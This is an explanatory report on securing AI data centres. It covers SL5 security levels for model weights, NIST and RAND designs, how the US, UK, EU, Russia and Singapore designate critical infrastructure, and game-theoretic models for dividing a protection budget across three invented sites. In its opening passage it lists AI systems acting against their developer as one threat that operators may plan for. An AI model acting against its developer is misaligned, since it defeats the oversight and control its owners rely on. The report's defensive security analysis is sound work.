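Operators don't have to apply every intelligence rule. Thiergart and colleagues say which ones they need depends on whether they mainly fear the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also fear sabotage, the theft of research ideas, and AI systems that act against their developer.

A server hall that only has to keep model weights in could reasonably have less soundproofing than a research office, where someone might overhear researchers discussing a new training method. Terabytes of weights can't be overheard through a wall. Radio shielding is harder to drop, because the encryption key that protects the weights is tiny by comparison, and even a weak radio signal might be enough to reveal it.

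An operator who fears sabotage has to protect parts of the site that contain no secrets, such as the substation and cooling plant at site A. If these have no network path to the weights, they belong in the Black Zone, where the strictest construction rules don't apply. But a saboteur would probably go there first, and rules for keeping secrets inside a room offer limited help in protecting a yard full of transformers. Thiergart and colleagues accept that SL5 may need an updated version of the directive, with additions for AI data centres.

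Two sites could both claim to follow the SL5 draft and still protect their power supplies quite differently. The developer therefore needs to decide which threats it wants to protect against before it hires an architect.

### Building before the model exists

Continuous shielding in the walls, floor and ceiling is much harder to add once the servers are running, whereas a company can tighten its password rules in a day. Location and layout also matter, because the draft relies on outer fences and controlled areas to catch intruders before they reach a Red Zone.

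For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues limit their first version to work with long lead times, such as construction, buying hardware and training a security organisation. They include chips because security features take years to develop, and buyers have to request them before the design is finished. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

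By paying for secure construction now, the developer buys the option to adopt some of the more disruptive rules only when it has a model that needs them. Suppose, using invented figures, that this construction adds $50 million to the cost of building site A and would cost $200 million to add later. Building it now is cheaper if the developer thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance of needing it. The threshold would be lower if the later work meant closing the site for a year.

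The developer has to estimate that chance before it knows what the site will hold. Grading a planned site means forecasting future models and attackers, whereas an assessor can observe or count most of the factors in the federal building score.

### A secure site for running models

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable. It didn't think products then on sale could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and it called for research into how a developer could serve a model to users at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a design for an SL5 inference site and concludes that operators can build one today with proven technology.

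The design strictly separates the parts of the system and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. An intruder who takes over the part that sends data in cannot pull the weights out through the same connection. Designers limit each component to the few functions it needs, and use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs of how a system behaves, on the most important parts.

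All this makes the site awkward to use. It has limited connections to the outside world, its software stays fixed, and few people can get in. RAND recommends this level of security for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would not suit site B well if the developer updates its product every few weeks and sells it to millions of people.

The change from "not possible" to "can be built today" is smaller than it sounds, because the new design gives up much of what makes a commercial service useful. RAND also urges others to start on detailed designs and prototypes, so its confidence is based on engineering judgement rather than experience with a working site.

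### The American government's first draft

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, published SP 800-239, an initial draft on AI data centres, on 27 July 2026. The draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. But *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment, meaning access to the computers, their management, computation and data storage.

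Guo and Tomlinson explicitly exclude the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel. A "correlative initiative" will cover those. Readers could easily miss these exclusions, because after the introduction Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" to mean only the data center's computing environment.

In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson call for categorising the security requirements of raw data, intermediate data and finished models. A site's grade could follow from these categories, but the draft doesn't grade sites. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centre security lacks established standards, guidelines and best practices.

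Some requirements in the security levels written for AI systems still matter for the building. Under the SL5 draft, each repair inside a Red Zone would need two cleared people or an escort. Hardware in the densest new AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so this rule could take up a lot of staff time at site A.

They also describe training one model across several data centres. Microsoft, for example, links distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. This gets around the power limits of a single site and helps training continue despite faults, but the model's security then depends partly on connections that attackers can target, including cables that run for miles outside the sites' fences.

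The SL5 draft would make training across sites very difficult. It requires each group of machines with direct access to protected weights to be in one building, and limits how fast data can leave. The limit works because models are large. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days. But training across sites also requires moving a lot of data, and anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out distributed training, and ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could be made safe enough.

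NIST is in the early stages of discussing buildings. For a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026) scheduled a session on facilities that covered construction, power, and physical and personnel security. Both of the session's chairs came from the Department of War's high-performance computing programme. NIST described the workshop's purpose as hearing what the community needs and discussing future directions.

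In late August 2026, the document history for Guo and Tomlinson's draft listed no other version. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but sites that want government customers might eventually have to meet it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that government contracts already require companies to follow other NIST publications, including SP 800-53, the agency's main catalogue of security controls. The firm helps clients comment on NIST drafts, so it has a reason to stress their importance, but the contract requirements it cites do exist.

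The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems until there is a standard for AI sites, and recording where AI hardware needs something different. The SL5 Task Force also builds on SP 800-53, partly because organisations that already use it would find the additions easier to adopt. Neither approach includes a way to decide which of an operator's sites need the strictest controls.

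### What developers promise, and what they have reached

Several AI developers have published voluntary safety frameworks that match a model's protection to its capabilities. RAND cites two from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such frameworks often define their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, much as RAND does, so a more capable model needs protection against stronger attackers.

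These frameworks did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures when RAND looked at them in 2024, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to judge a building's security. One developer could interpret a promise to resist crime syndicates as requiring a locked cage in a rented hall, while another could interpret it as requiring a guarded campus. RAND offered its levels partly to fill this gap.

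Published estimates of which security levels organisations have reached are vague. Many of RAND's experts believed in 2024 that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who set five similar levels for protecting research know-how, write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures. Both estimates are general impressions rather than findings from inspections of particular sites.

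There is more evidence about SL5, the highest level. A task force hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, so it clearly doesn't think that developers have reached it yet. Thiergart and colleagues thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors to their draft, but caution that being named doesn't mean endorsing all of it. The security chiefs' involvement is a sign of interest, but it doesn't commit either company to building anything.

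An insurer or government that wanted to know the level of site A would therefore have to go and look.

### When one model is in many buildings

Once a developer has chosen a security level for a model, it has to decide what level each site needs. The simplest rule, which works for theft, is to give each site the level required by the most sensitive model it holds. If the model served from site B needs SL4, so does site B, even though it is only two floors of a shared building.

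RAND points out that if less secure copies of a model exist, a thief can still steal the weights however good the security is elsewhere. A model is therefore only as well protected as the least secure site with a full copy. If site A reaches SL4 and site B only SL2, the model has SL2 protection, and much of the extra money spent at site A does nothing to keep that model secret.

Strengthening one site does little to protect a model that is also served from other sites. Suppose that site A, site B and the four other sites serving the same model each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing a copy to theft, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 per cent. Cutting the risk at site A to 0.1 per cent reduces the total only to 5.0 per cent, while doing the same at all six sites reduces it to 0.6 per cent. Upgrading only site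 A would help even less against a spy who can tell which site is weakest and needs only one copy.

RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's own use, public service over the internet, and use on another organisation's premises. The last is the hardest to grade, because the developer may not control the building. Shared sites such as B raise a similar problem. Guo and Tomlinson call the relationship between users, model owner and data centre operator a three-way "trust dilemma", because each has something to protect from the others.

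A developer can avoid paying for SL4 everywhere by keeping fewer copies of the model. But this makes the remaining sites more attractive to saboteurs, so the best number of sites for secrecy may be too small for reliability. For example, if the developer closed the four other sites that serve the model, customers could get it only from site B, and the loss from an attack there would rise from moderate to high.

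Another approach is to keep different models at different sites. The SL5 draft describes a network with no outside connections, so a site that follows it can't serve the public. The draft is mainly meant for developers close to automating their own AI research, who may find a model more valuable for internal use than as a product. Such a developer could keep its strongest model at an SL5 site and sell a weaker one from a site with a lower security level. This arrangement stops working once the company decides to sell the stronger model, and it could face considerable commercial pressure to do so.

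Encryption might eventually let a developer place the same model in less secure buildings. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. If this worked perfectly, someone who stole a server from site B would get nothing usable, and the building could have a lower security level for theft. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw the technology as an important next step, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues report that in 2026 the makers of commercial products still exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to resist, so a developer can't safely rely on these products to justify weaker locks at site B.

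A site may also need more than one level for theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research know-how, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. At site A, that could mean a heavily protected server hall next to fairly ordinary offices. The two levels can't be set entirely separately, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Protecting those techniques also requires a suitable level for the weights.

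When a site's security level depends on the models it holds, the level can change much faster than the building. If the developer published the model held at site B, the site's level would lapse, and loading a new secret model the next day would restore it. An accurate record of where the copies are is therefore as important as the grade, and RAND asks for monitoring of copies from SL2 upwards. If one copy were forgotten at site C, the model would be only as well protected as an empty building on an industrial estate at night.

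## Which data centres governments treat as critical

RAND's security levels focus on protecting model weights, whereas governments decide which infrastructure is critical by considering the harm to the public if a service fails. Much of the law they apply predates concern about stolen weights. Britain added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The United States still had no separate sector for them in June 2026, and the people who want one disagree about what it would achieve. These decisions determine which operators answer to a regulator for their physical security and which can rely on their own risk assessment.

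### Listing sites or tracing functions

A government can list the sites whose loss would do the most damage, or it can list the functions the country depends on, such as supplying electricity, and work back to the sites needed for each one. American agencies have tried both, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the results.

A US law passed after the September 2001 attacks defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Department of Homeland Security asked states and territories to nominate assets, and its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. It included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants and dams. Entries were also counted inconsistently. San Francisco entered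 its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations separately. AI data centres would raise the same counting problem, since an official could enter a data centre as one asset or list its substation, cooling plant and server halls separately.

In 2007 the US Congress asked for a separate, classified list of the most important assets. After 2009 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) judged nominations by four consequences: deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation, and harm to national security. The list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top level. Some states declined to take part, and several said they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a complex system failing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, runs the programme. In 2022 Congress's auditors reported that CISA and other users thought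 the results were of little use.

Site A would do badly on two of the four tests, because its destruction would probably kill few people and would not force a town to evacuate. It might qualify on economic loss, because its chips would cost billions of dollars to replace, or on national security, if officials thought the interrupted training run mattered to the country. Site B is less likely to qualify because four other sites can serve the same model, and site C has almost no chance of qualifying.

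Theft of model weights fits the statutory definition poorly, because someone who copies the model at site B neither incapacitates nor destroys anything. Officials could still count the theft as harm to national security, but the definition doesn't require them to consider it.

CISA took the other approach soon after its creation in 2018, when it published 55 National Critical Functions under four headings: connect, distribute, manage and supply. The Congressional Research Service explains that this approach is meant to make any single asset less critical. Suppose hospitals across the country use the model at site B to sort emergency calls. An analyst tracing that function would find site B, the four other sites, and the power and network connections that all five need. The best investment might then be spare capacity at the other sites rather than better locks at site B.

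Tracing vital functions to the sites they depend on could also raise site C's rank. If the local ambulance service used a model there to plan routes and had no backup, site C would be critical to that district, although no national list would have included a small building on an industrial estate. Site A would drop off the list, because no public service depends on a training run, unless the government decided that training advanced models was itself a vital function.

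The two methods can therefore rank the sites in nearly opposite orders. A list works well for assets that would be hard to replace, while tracing works well for services that many people use, provided the analyst can identify the customers. That is difficult for a cloud company's site, where the customers may be confidential and may change every week.

Officials may be unable to identify the critical sites at all. Allied planners in the Second World War had persistent difficulty finding the few factories whose loss would cripple the enemy's economy, and that economy often adapted even when the bombing succeeded. Defenders know more about their own economy than those planners did about the enemy's, but the failed asset lists suggest that they don't always know enough.

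American policy now mixes the two methods. A presidential memorandum of April 2024, NSM-22, required CISA to identify "Systemically Important Entities", organisations whose infrastructure could cause cascading national harm if it failed. Because CISA identifies whole organisations, a single designation could cover the developer at sites A and B without anyone deciding which of its buildings mattered more.

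### Britain's designation and its size thresholds

Britain has designated its whole data centre industry as critical. In a debate on planning rules, a minister said the government had made data centres a sub-sector of communications because their "loss or compromise" could severely affect essential services or have a significant impact on national security, defence or the functioning of the state (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

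The word "compromise" makes this test better suited to AI than the American one, because a spy who copied the weights at site B would have compromised the site. But a designation that covers the whole sub-sector gives all three sites the same status, so nobody can use it to decide where to put guards.

The designation also did not bring data centres under Britain's cyber regulations. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a legal briefing, explains that the Bill would do so by making data centres a new category of essential service. The Bill would cover data centres whose computing equipment has a rated load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts for enterprise data centres, which companies run solely for their own computing needs. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee the data centres covered.

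Suppose that site B is rated at 6 megawatts and site C at 0.8. The Bill would cover sites A and B but not C. It would also cover site C if the site added 0.2 megawatts of equipment, even if it still held nothing secret. The Bill would not cover a 6-megawatt laboratory where a developer tested its most advanced model for its own purposes, because the higher enterprise threshold would apply.

The thresholds also put very different sites in one category. Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). At 500 megawatts, site A would equal a quarter of that, yet it would be in the same category as a 1-megawatt hall.

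The Bill's definition of a data centre service covers the building, the electricity supply, the cooling, and the security and resilience systems, so cameras and door controls would be part of the regulated service. But the 2018 regulations that the Bill amends concern the security of network and information systems. They require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against the risks to those systems, and they don't prescribe fences, guards or response times. An operator would still have to judge how much physical protection was proportionate, and defend that judgement to Ofcom.

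Responsibility could be unclear in a shared building such as site B. The 2018 regulations already cover cloud services. To avoid duplicate duties, Microsoft wants the Bill to exclude data centres that a company operates only to deliver another regulated service. The request is reasonable for a cloud company that owns its buildings. At site B, though, the landlord controls the outer doors, so the cloud company's duties could not replace the landlord's.

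By the autumn of 2026, the Bill had reached the Report stage in the House of Lords, one of its last stages, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment intended to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen, as reported in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A week earlier, ministers had said they would explore strengthening the Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). These changes treat AI as a source of attacks and would not make a site's duties depend on the value of the model inside it.

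Britain also has a scheme that selects by function. The Treasury can designate suppliers to the financial sector as Critical Third Parties. The Bank of England and two financial regulators then jointly oversee them, but only for the services that the financial system relies on. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the Treasury recently designated five more. The government expects the number of designations to stay small. If banks came to depend on the model at site B, this scheme could cover the service from all five sites. It still would not cover site A, where the developer trains the next version.

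Britain also uses the label "strategic" for data centres. Under a voluntary covenant published in October 2026, strategic data centres that pass certain tests get help connecting faster to the electricity grid. The label has little to do with security. Clark and colleagues describe tests of local benefit, such as environmental standards and investment in skills, but do not include physical protection in their summary of the tests. The government could have asked for stronger protection in return for the faster connection, since developers badly want one.

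### The American argument over a seventeenth sector

The United States divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, each with a federal agency responsible for managing its risks. Data centres have no sector of their own. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Congress that they fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) handles both sectors, so the split matters less than it would if each had a different agency. But the latest communications plan that the public can easily find dates from 2015, and outsiders can't tell how CISA assesses data centres.

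Montgomery was speaking on 29 April 2026 at a hearing of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, less than two months after drones hit Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the current framework doesn't make clear which agency should understand the risk, work with industry or lead the response to an attack, ClearanceJobs reported.

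Montgomery asked for a seventeenth sector for space systems. For data centres, he recommended that Congress make CISA explain where they fit in the existing sectors, and then decide whether they need stronger support.

*Securing the Stack* (2026), published in June by the American Security Project, a Washington research group, proposes making AI data centres the seventeenth US critical infrastructure sector. It also calls for federal minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity, and more staff and money for CISA. The group points out that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, and that owners often don't have to report intrusions. Both gaps matter for sites A and B, where an insider could reach the weights without breaking in.

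Supporters also point out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 per cent of the cloud market, by Montgomery's figures. In October 2025, a configuration error in one Amazon region disrupted airlines, phone companies and banks. The outage is good evidence that many services can depend on the same provider, but weaker evidence that data centres need physical protection, which would not have prevented the error.

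In the CyberScoop opinion article *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list*, Grant Geyer of the security company Claroty argues that if AI helps armed forces fight, an enemy will want to attack the places that train and run it. Unlike the argument from outages, this one applies to site A as well as site B. But most of his advice is about keeping services running during an attack, and it would do little to stop a spy.

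The critics quoted by ClearanceJobs mostly accept that data centres are important but doubt that labelling them critical would protect them. Doc McConnell of Finite State, another security company, saw more value in owners and government identifying risks together and pooling resources. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought the label would help only if it brought clear responsibility and a workable response. He warned that policymakers would "trade substance for ceremony" if CISA lost capacity while data centres became more important. Many people on both sides sell security services, so they have an interest in more security spending.

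Evidence supports Krell's worry about capacity. Montgomery cites CISA's own estimate that 40 per cent of posts in key mission areas were vacant. According to press reports, its division for working with industry had its staff cut by up to 95 per cent. DHS had also suspended the council that let companies discuss their weaknesses with government in confidence, and had not replaced it by the time of the hearing. A new sector would give CISA, or another agency, more work when there were already too few staff for the existing work.

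It is also unclear what a designation would force an owner to do. The American Security Project writes that each sector's agency has the authority to set minimum security requirements, but the Congressional Research Service describes the sector arrangements as voluntary partnerships. Some agencies regulate their sectors under separate laws, which may explain the difference. If Congress created a sector without giving its agency the power to make rules, the developer could decline to put extra guards at site A.

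The sector would also need a boundary. Site C runs AI models, so a sector defined as AI data centres would include both it and site A. Site B shares a building with tenants who may have nothing to do with AI, and the sector's agency would have to decide whether their floors were part of the sector.

In March 2025 the Trump administration directed federal agencies to hand most of the management of infrastructure risk to the states. A state may know its own roads and police better than CISA does, but some states had already told federal auditors that they could not model the consequences of a failure. A state would also have little reason to pay to protect site A against a theft that would do most of its harm elsewhere.

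### American rules that depend on the customer

The US government sets physical security rules for data centres that it owns or uses as a customer. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 expanded the minimum requirements for federal agencies' own data centres, including baseline physical security. Commercial cloud sites that host federal AI systems must meet the physical security requirements of FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. The American Security Project notes that FedRAMP does not cover private operators of critical infrastructure, and that few of the rules that do apply to them set a physical security baseline for the data centres they use.

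If a federal agency began using the model at site B, the cloud company might need stronger access controls there, although the weights' value to a thief would not change. Site A could remain outside the scheme if no federal system ran there, even though the developer trained the model on its servers.

The AI Action Plan promised standards for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. According to the American Security Project, the standards had not been published as of June 2026. NIST released a draft in July, but it did not cover the data centre building.

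Section 1543 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 gave the Department of Defense until December 2026 to study how to deter cyberattacks on defence data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. Section 1513 orders the department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI technology it acquires. Defence contracts could eventually extend those standards to privately owned sites, but a developer with no defence customers would not have to follow them.

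A data centre's location matters in American law mainly when foreign investment is involved. *Data Center Security*, a guide published by the law firm WilmerHale in November 2026, advises developers to check whether a planned site is near a listed military installation or inside a covered port, because that can bring a property deal under federal review. The test concerns what a foreign owner might do to the nearby base, so a site 40 minutes from the nearest police station raises no concern under it.

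### European, Russian and Singaporean rules

The European Union divides the subject between two directives from 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers physical threats, including sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters. It required member states to identify critical entities in eleven sectors, including digital infrastructure, by July 2026. The criteria include how many users rely on a service, how large an area a failure would affect and whether alternatives exist, so a state would probably consider the four sites that can replace site B.

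However, Article 8 of the directive exempts digital infrastructure from most of the duties that would normally follow, including the duty to take physical resilience measures. European lawmakers left those to the second directive, NIS2, which is mainly about cybersecurity but also covers the physical environment of computer systems. Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks* notes that data centre operators, cloud companies and managed service providers may each have duties under NIS2 to manage risks and report incidents.

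NIS2 mostly applies to medium-sized and large firms, so site C's operator may be too small to be covered. The directive's preamble also excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. If site A only trained its owner's models, it would probably not count as a data centre service, although the developer might have duties because of its other business. The exclusion makes sense for an ordinary company's server room, whose failure would hurt mainly that company, but much less sense for a site where the public would bear the losses from a theft.

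In August 2026, Russia introduced a stronger power over owners than any of these governments has. It can take control of critical infrastructure that it judges poorly protected against drones. Losing control of a site should worry an owner more than a fine would. But because the power only covers protection against drones, an owner could spend all its security money on stopping them and leave the server room easy for an insider to rob.

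Singapore regulates data centres through licensing under the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which its parliament passed on 7 October 2026, as The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reported. An operator needs a licence if its operations require at least 10 megawatts, or if it earns an average of at least 100 million Singapore dollars a year from users in the country over three years. About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres meet one of these tests. Licence holders must address physical security as well as fire, flood, power cuts and configuration errors, and the regulator can fine them up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10 per cent of their local turnover. These duties are binding, unlike the financial regulator's guidelines for banks.

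### What the criteria measure

The table shows how the main rules would apply to the three invented sites if each were in the country concerned. It uses the power ratings assumed for the British Bill.

| Rule | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sites, by loss if destroyed | Probably in | Probably out | Out |
| Tracing vital functions | In only if training counts as one | Service in, but four other sites provide it | In only if a vital local service relies on it |
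| British designation | In | In | In |
| British Bill | In | In | Out |
| FedRAMP | In only if it hosts federal systems | Same | Same |
| EU's NIS2 | Probably out if purely in-house | In if the operator is large enough | Out if the operator is small |
| Singapore's licence | In | In only on revenue | Out on power; probably out on revenue |

None of these rules depends on whether a site holds secret model weights. Power is a fair guide to how much hardware a site contains, and so to how hard a training cluster would be to replace after sabotage. It is a poor guide to the risk of theft, because even a small site can hold a full copy of the weights. Revenue reflects how many customers would notice an outage, but it can understate the importance of a training site, which may have no customers.

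Ownership is an equally unreliable guide to how much security a data centre needs. Britain and the EU regulate in-house sites less strictly because other companies don't depend on them, but a developer may keep its strongest model in-house while it is too sensitive to sell.

Location gets even less attention. Barnett and Wilson argue in *Changing hybrid threat to data centres* that a site's customers, ownership, location and surrounding infrastructure can all change the threat it faces, and they advise operators to start by asking who might attack it and why. They work for a security consultancy that sells this kind of assessment, but the police arrival times at sites A and B support them on location. None of the thresholds includes these factors, though a general duty to manage risk may lead an operator to consider them.

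Governments have practical reasons for using cruder measures such as power rating. An inspector can check a site's power rating in an afternoon, and it rarely changes quickly, whereas a developer can move a model between buildings in a day. A regulator could use megawatts to decide who has to register, then require each operator to declare, in confidence, whether it holds the weights of any model above a set level of capability. Small sites would have to declare this too, or site C would be missing from the register. The register would be very useful to a spy, so the regulator would have to protect it about as well as the sites it listed.

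## Models of dividing a protection budget among sites

A regulator with a complete register of sites would still have to divide money and guards among them. One method is to multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence for each site and protect the sites with the highest scores first. Critics object that an attacker can study the defences before choosing a target, so the threat to each site changes as soon as the defender acts. Economists have built models that include the attacker's choice. In these models the best allocation often spends nothing at some sites, which is sound only if the defender knows what those sites hold.

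### What the risk formula leaves out

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined methods that use this formula to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure. One weakness is that the three factors can depend on one another. Suppose the door sensors at site C fail on half of all nights, and an intruder succeeds 90 per cent of the time when they fail and 10 per cent when they work. A tester who visits on random nights would put the vulnerability at 50 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of an attempt, the formula gives a 2.5 per cent chance of a successful break-in. But an intruder who checks the sensors first will come only on a night when they have failed, which makes the true chance 4.5 per cent.

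Attackers may also react to the defender's estimates. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking skips the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting to fail, and tries the middle one. The attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might copy whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would come true as reliably as an informed one. Probabilistic risk assessment is better suited to hazards such as storms and generator faults, which don't react to forecasts.

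Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can do research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, which they suggest could involve two port cities, a successful attack on either would kill a million people. Both sides believe that an attack on the first port has a 30 per cent chance of success and an attack on the second 60 per cent. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at each. The standard analysis predicts an attack on the second port, so the defender would spend all the money there. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on the second port would work, and will go to the first port if not, protecting only the second port saves 540,000 lives on average, while partly protecting both saves 576,000. If the attacker's research can't change the odds much, protecting only the second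 port is still best. The right plan therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the formula doesn't include.

Records of past attacks can also be a poor guide to which attacks to defend against. Brown and Cox give invented records in which 46 per cent of attacks of one type succeeded, compared with 11 per cent of another. The first type succeeded more often because elite attackers carried out most of those attacks, while ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of the second type. Within each group of attackers, the second type worked about twice as often as the first. Strengthening defences against the first type because of its higher overall success rate would push both groups towards the method that works better for them. An operator that used burglary records to plan against a foreign intelligence service could make a similar mistake.

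An operator can still use the formula to compare two locks for one site if the thief will come whichever lock the operator buys. The formula is much less suitable for deciding which sites to protect, because that decision affects where the thief goes.

### Games between a defender and an attacker

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions that depend on what someone else will do. Powell (2007) used it in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* to study a defender with a limited budget and several sites. In his simplest case, money spent at one site has no effect on any other.

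Sandler and Siqueira (2008), in *Games and Terrorism*, explain the two-site case. If the chance of an attack on each site were fixed, the defender would divide the budget so that the last dollar spent at each site prevented the same expected loss. But as the first site becomes safer, the attacker turns to the second. In their illustration, the defender should therefore spend less on the first site and more on the second than if the chances of attack were fixed.

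Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, found that when the attacker chooses after the defender has allocated its budget, the defender should make the attacker's best remaining option as poor as possible, even if the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss. The defender also does not need to randomise, unlike in many games where both sides choose at once.

Powell's rule requires the defender to know what the attacker values. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) studies a defender who doesn't. Bier (2005), in a report with the same main title, sets out the assumptions. The attacker strikes one site, sees all the defences and knows how much he values each target. The defender can only assign probabilities to the attacker's possible preferences. Each additional dollar spent at a site reduces the attacker's chance of success by less than the one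 before, and no amount reduces it to zero.

Bier and her co-authors found that the best plan may leave a site with no protection, even if an attack there would certainly succeed. If a site is worth much less than the others, an attack on it is fairly unlikely and would cause little loss, so the money does more good elsewhere. Leaving a site unprotected is more likely to be the best choice when the budget is tight and the sites differ widely in value. Bier used the result to criticise American security grants, which guaranteed each state 0.75 per cent of the total for state preparedness. An official in a rural county of Washington state said the county was getting equipment that it wouldn't use and that could have gone to Seattle.

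Hausken (2014), in another paper called *Choosing what to protect*, describes a model by Nikoofal and Zhuang in which the defender knows only upper and lower limits for each target's value to the attacker, and protects every target. The case for spending nothing at a site is therefore weaker when the defender has only a rough idea of what the attacker wants.

### A budget for three sites

To illustrate the budget rule, suppose a successful attack causes a loss of 100 at site A, 40 at site B and 10 at site C, in invented units. These values suit sabotage, because other sites can take over from site B but not from site A. Spending x on a site reduces the expected loss from an attack there to the site's value times e^(−x), so one unit of spending leaves about 37 per cent of the original loss. The defender has 2 units to spend and wants to make the largest of the three expected losses as small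 as possible.

The defender should spend first on site A, which has the worst loss. Spending 0.92 there lowers its expected loss to 40, the same as site B's. After that, the defender has to protect both, because improving only one would leave the other as the worst. Splitting the remaining 1.08 equally brings spending to 1.46 at site A and 0.54 at site B, and lowers the expected loss at each to 23.3. Site C gets nothing because its loss of 10 is already lower.

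An equal split would put 0.67 at each site. It would cut the loss at site C to 5.1 but leave a loss of 51.3 at site A, more than twice the worst loss under the graded plan.

The graded plan might even prevent the attack. Bier's model can include an opportunity cost, which is what the attacker gives up or risks by attacking, such as money, people or retaliation. If the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss and the attacker needs an expected gain of at least 25 to make an attack worthwhile, the graded plan deters the attack but the equal split doesn't. But once the opportunity cost is high enough to make an attack unlikely anyway, spending more on protection achieves little. Bier notes that countries spend little on defending against their allies.

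### When the grade is wrong

Suppose that an engineer has left secret model weights on a server at site C, so the site is actually worth 60. The graded plan spends nothing there, so its worst loss rises from 23.3 to 60. Under the equal split, the loss at site C is 30.8, and the worst loss is still 51.3, at site A. The equal split now does better, although it did much worse when the grades were right.

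The table compares these options with two other plans. One spends a tenth of the budget at site C as a baseline before grading the rest, and the other treats site C as worth 60 from the start.

| Plan | Spent on A, B and C | Worst loss if C is worth 10 | Worst loss if C is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 1.46, 0.54, 0 | 23.3 | 60.0 |
| Equal split | 0.67 each | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Small baseline, then graded | 1.36, 0.44, 0.20 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
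| Graded as if C is worth 60 | 1.14, 0.23, 0.63 | 31.9 | 31.9 |

With these numbers, an equal split is a poor way to guard against misgrading. Giving every site a modest minimum and dividing the rest of the money by grade works better, whether the inventory is right or wrong. Compared with dividing the whole budget by grade, it does only slightly worse when the inventory is right and reduces the damage somewhat when it is wrong.

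Grading a site too low also raises the worst loss more in this example than grading it too high. If the defender treats site C as worth 60 when it is really worth 10, the worst loss is 8.6 higher than under the best plan. If the defender treats it as worth 10 when it is really worth 60, the worst loss is 28.1 higher. Smaller mistakes may make no difference. The graded plan would be the same if site C were worth 20, because 20 is still below the worst loss at the other two sites. Before leaving a site unprotected, an operator should therefore ask for the site's highest plausible value as well as the best estimate.

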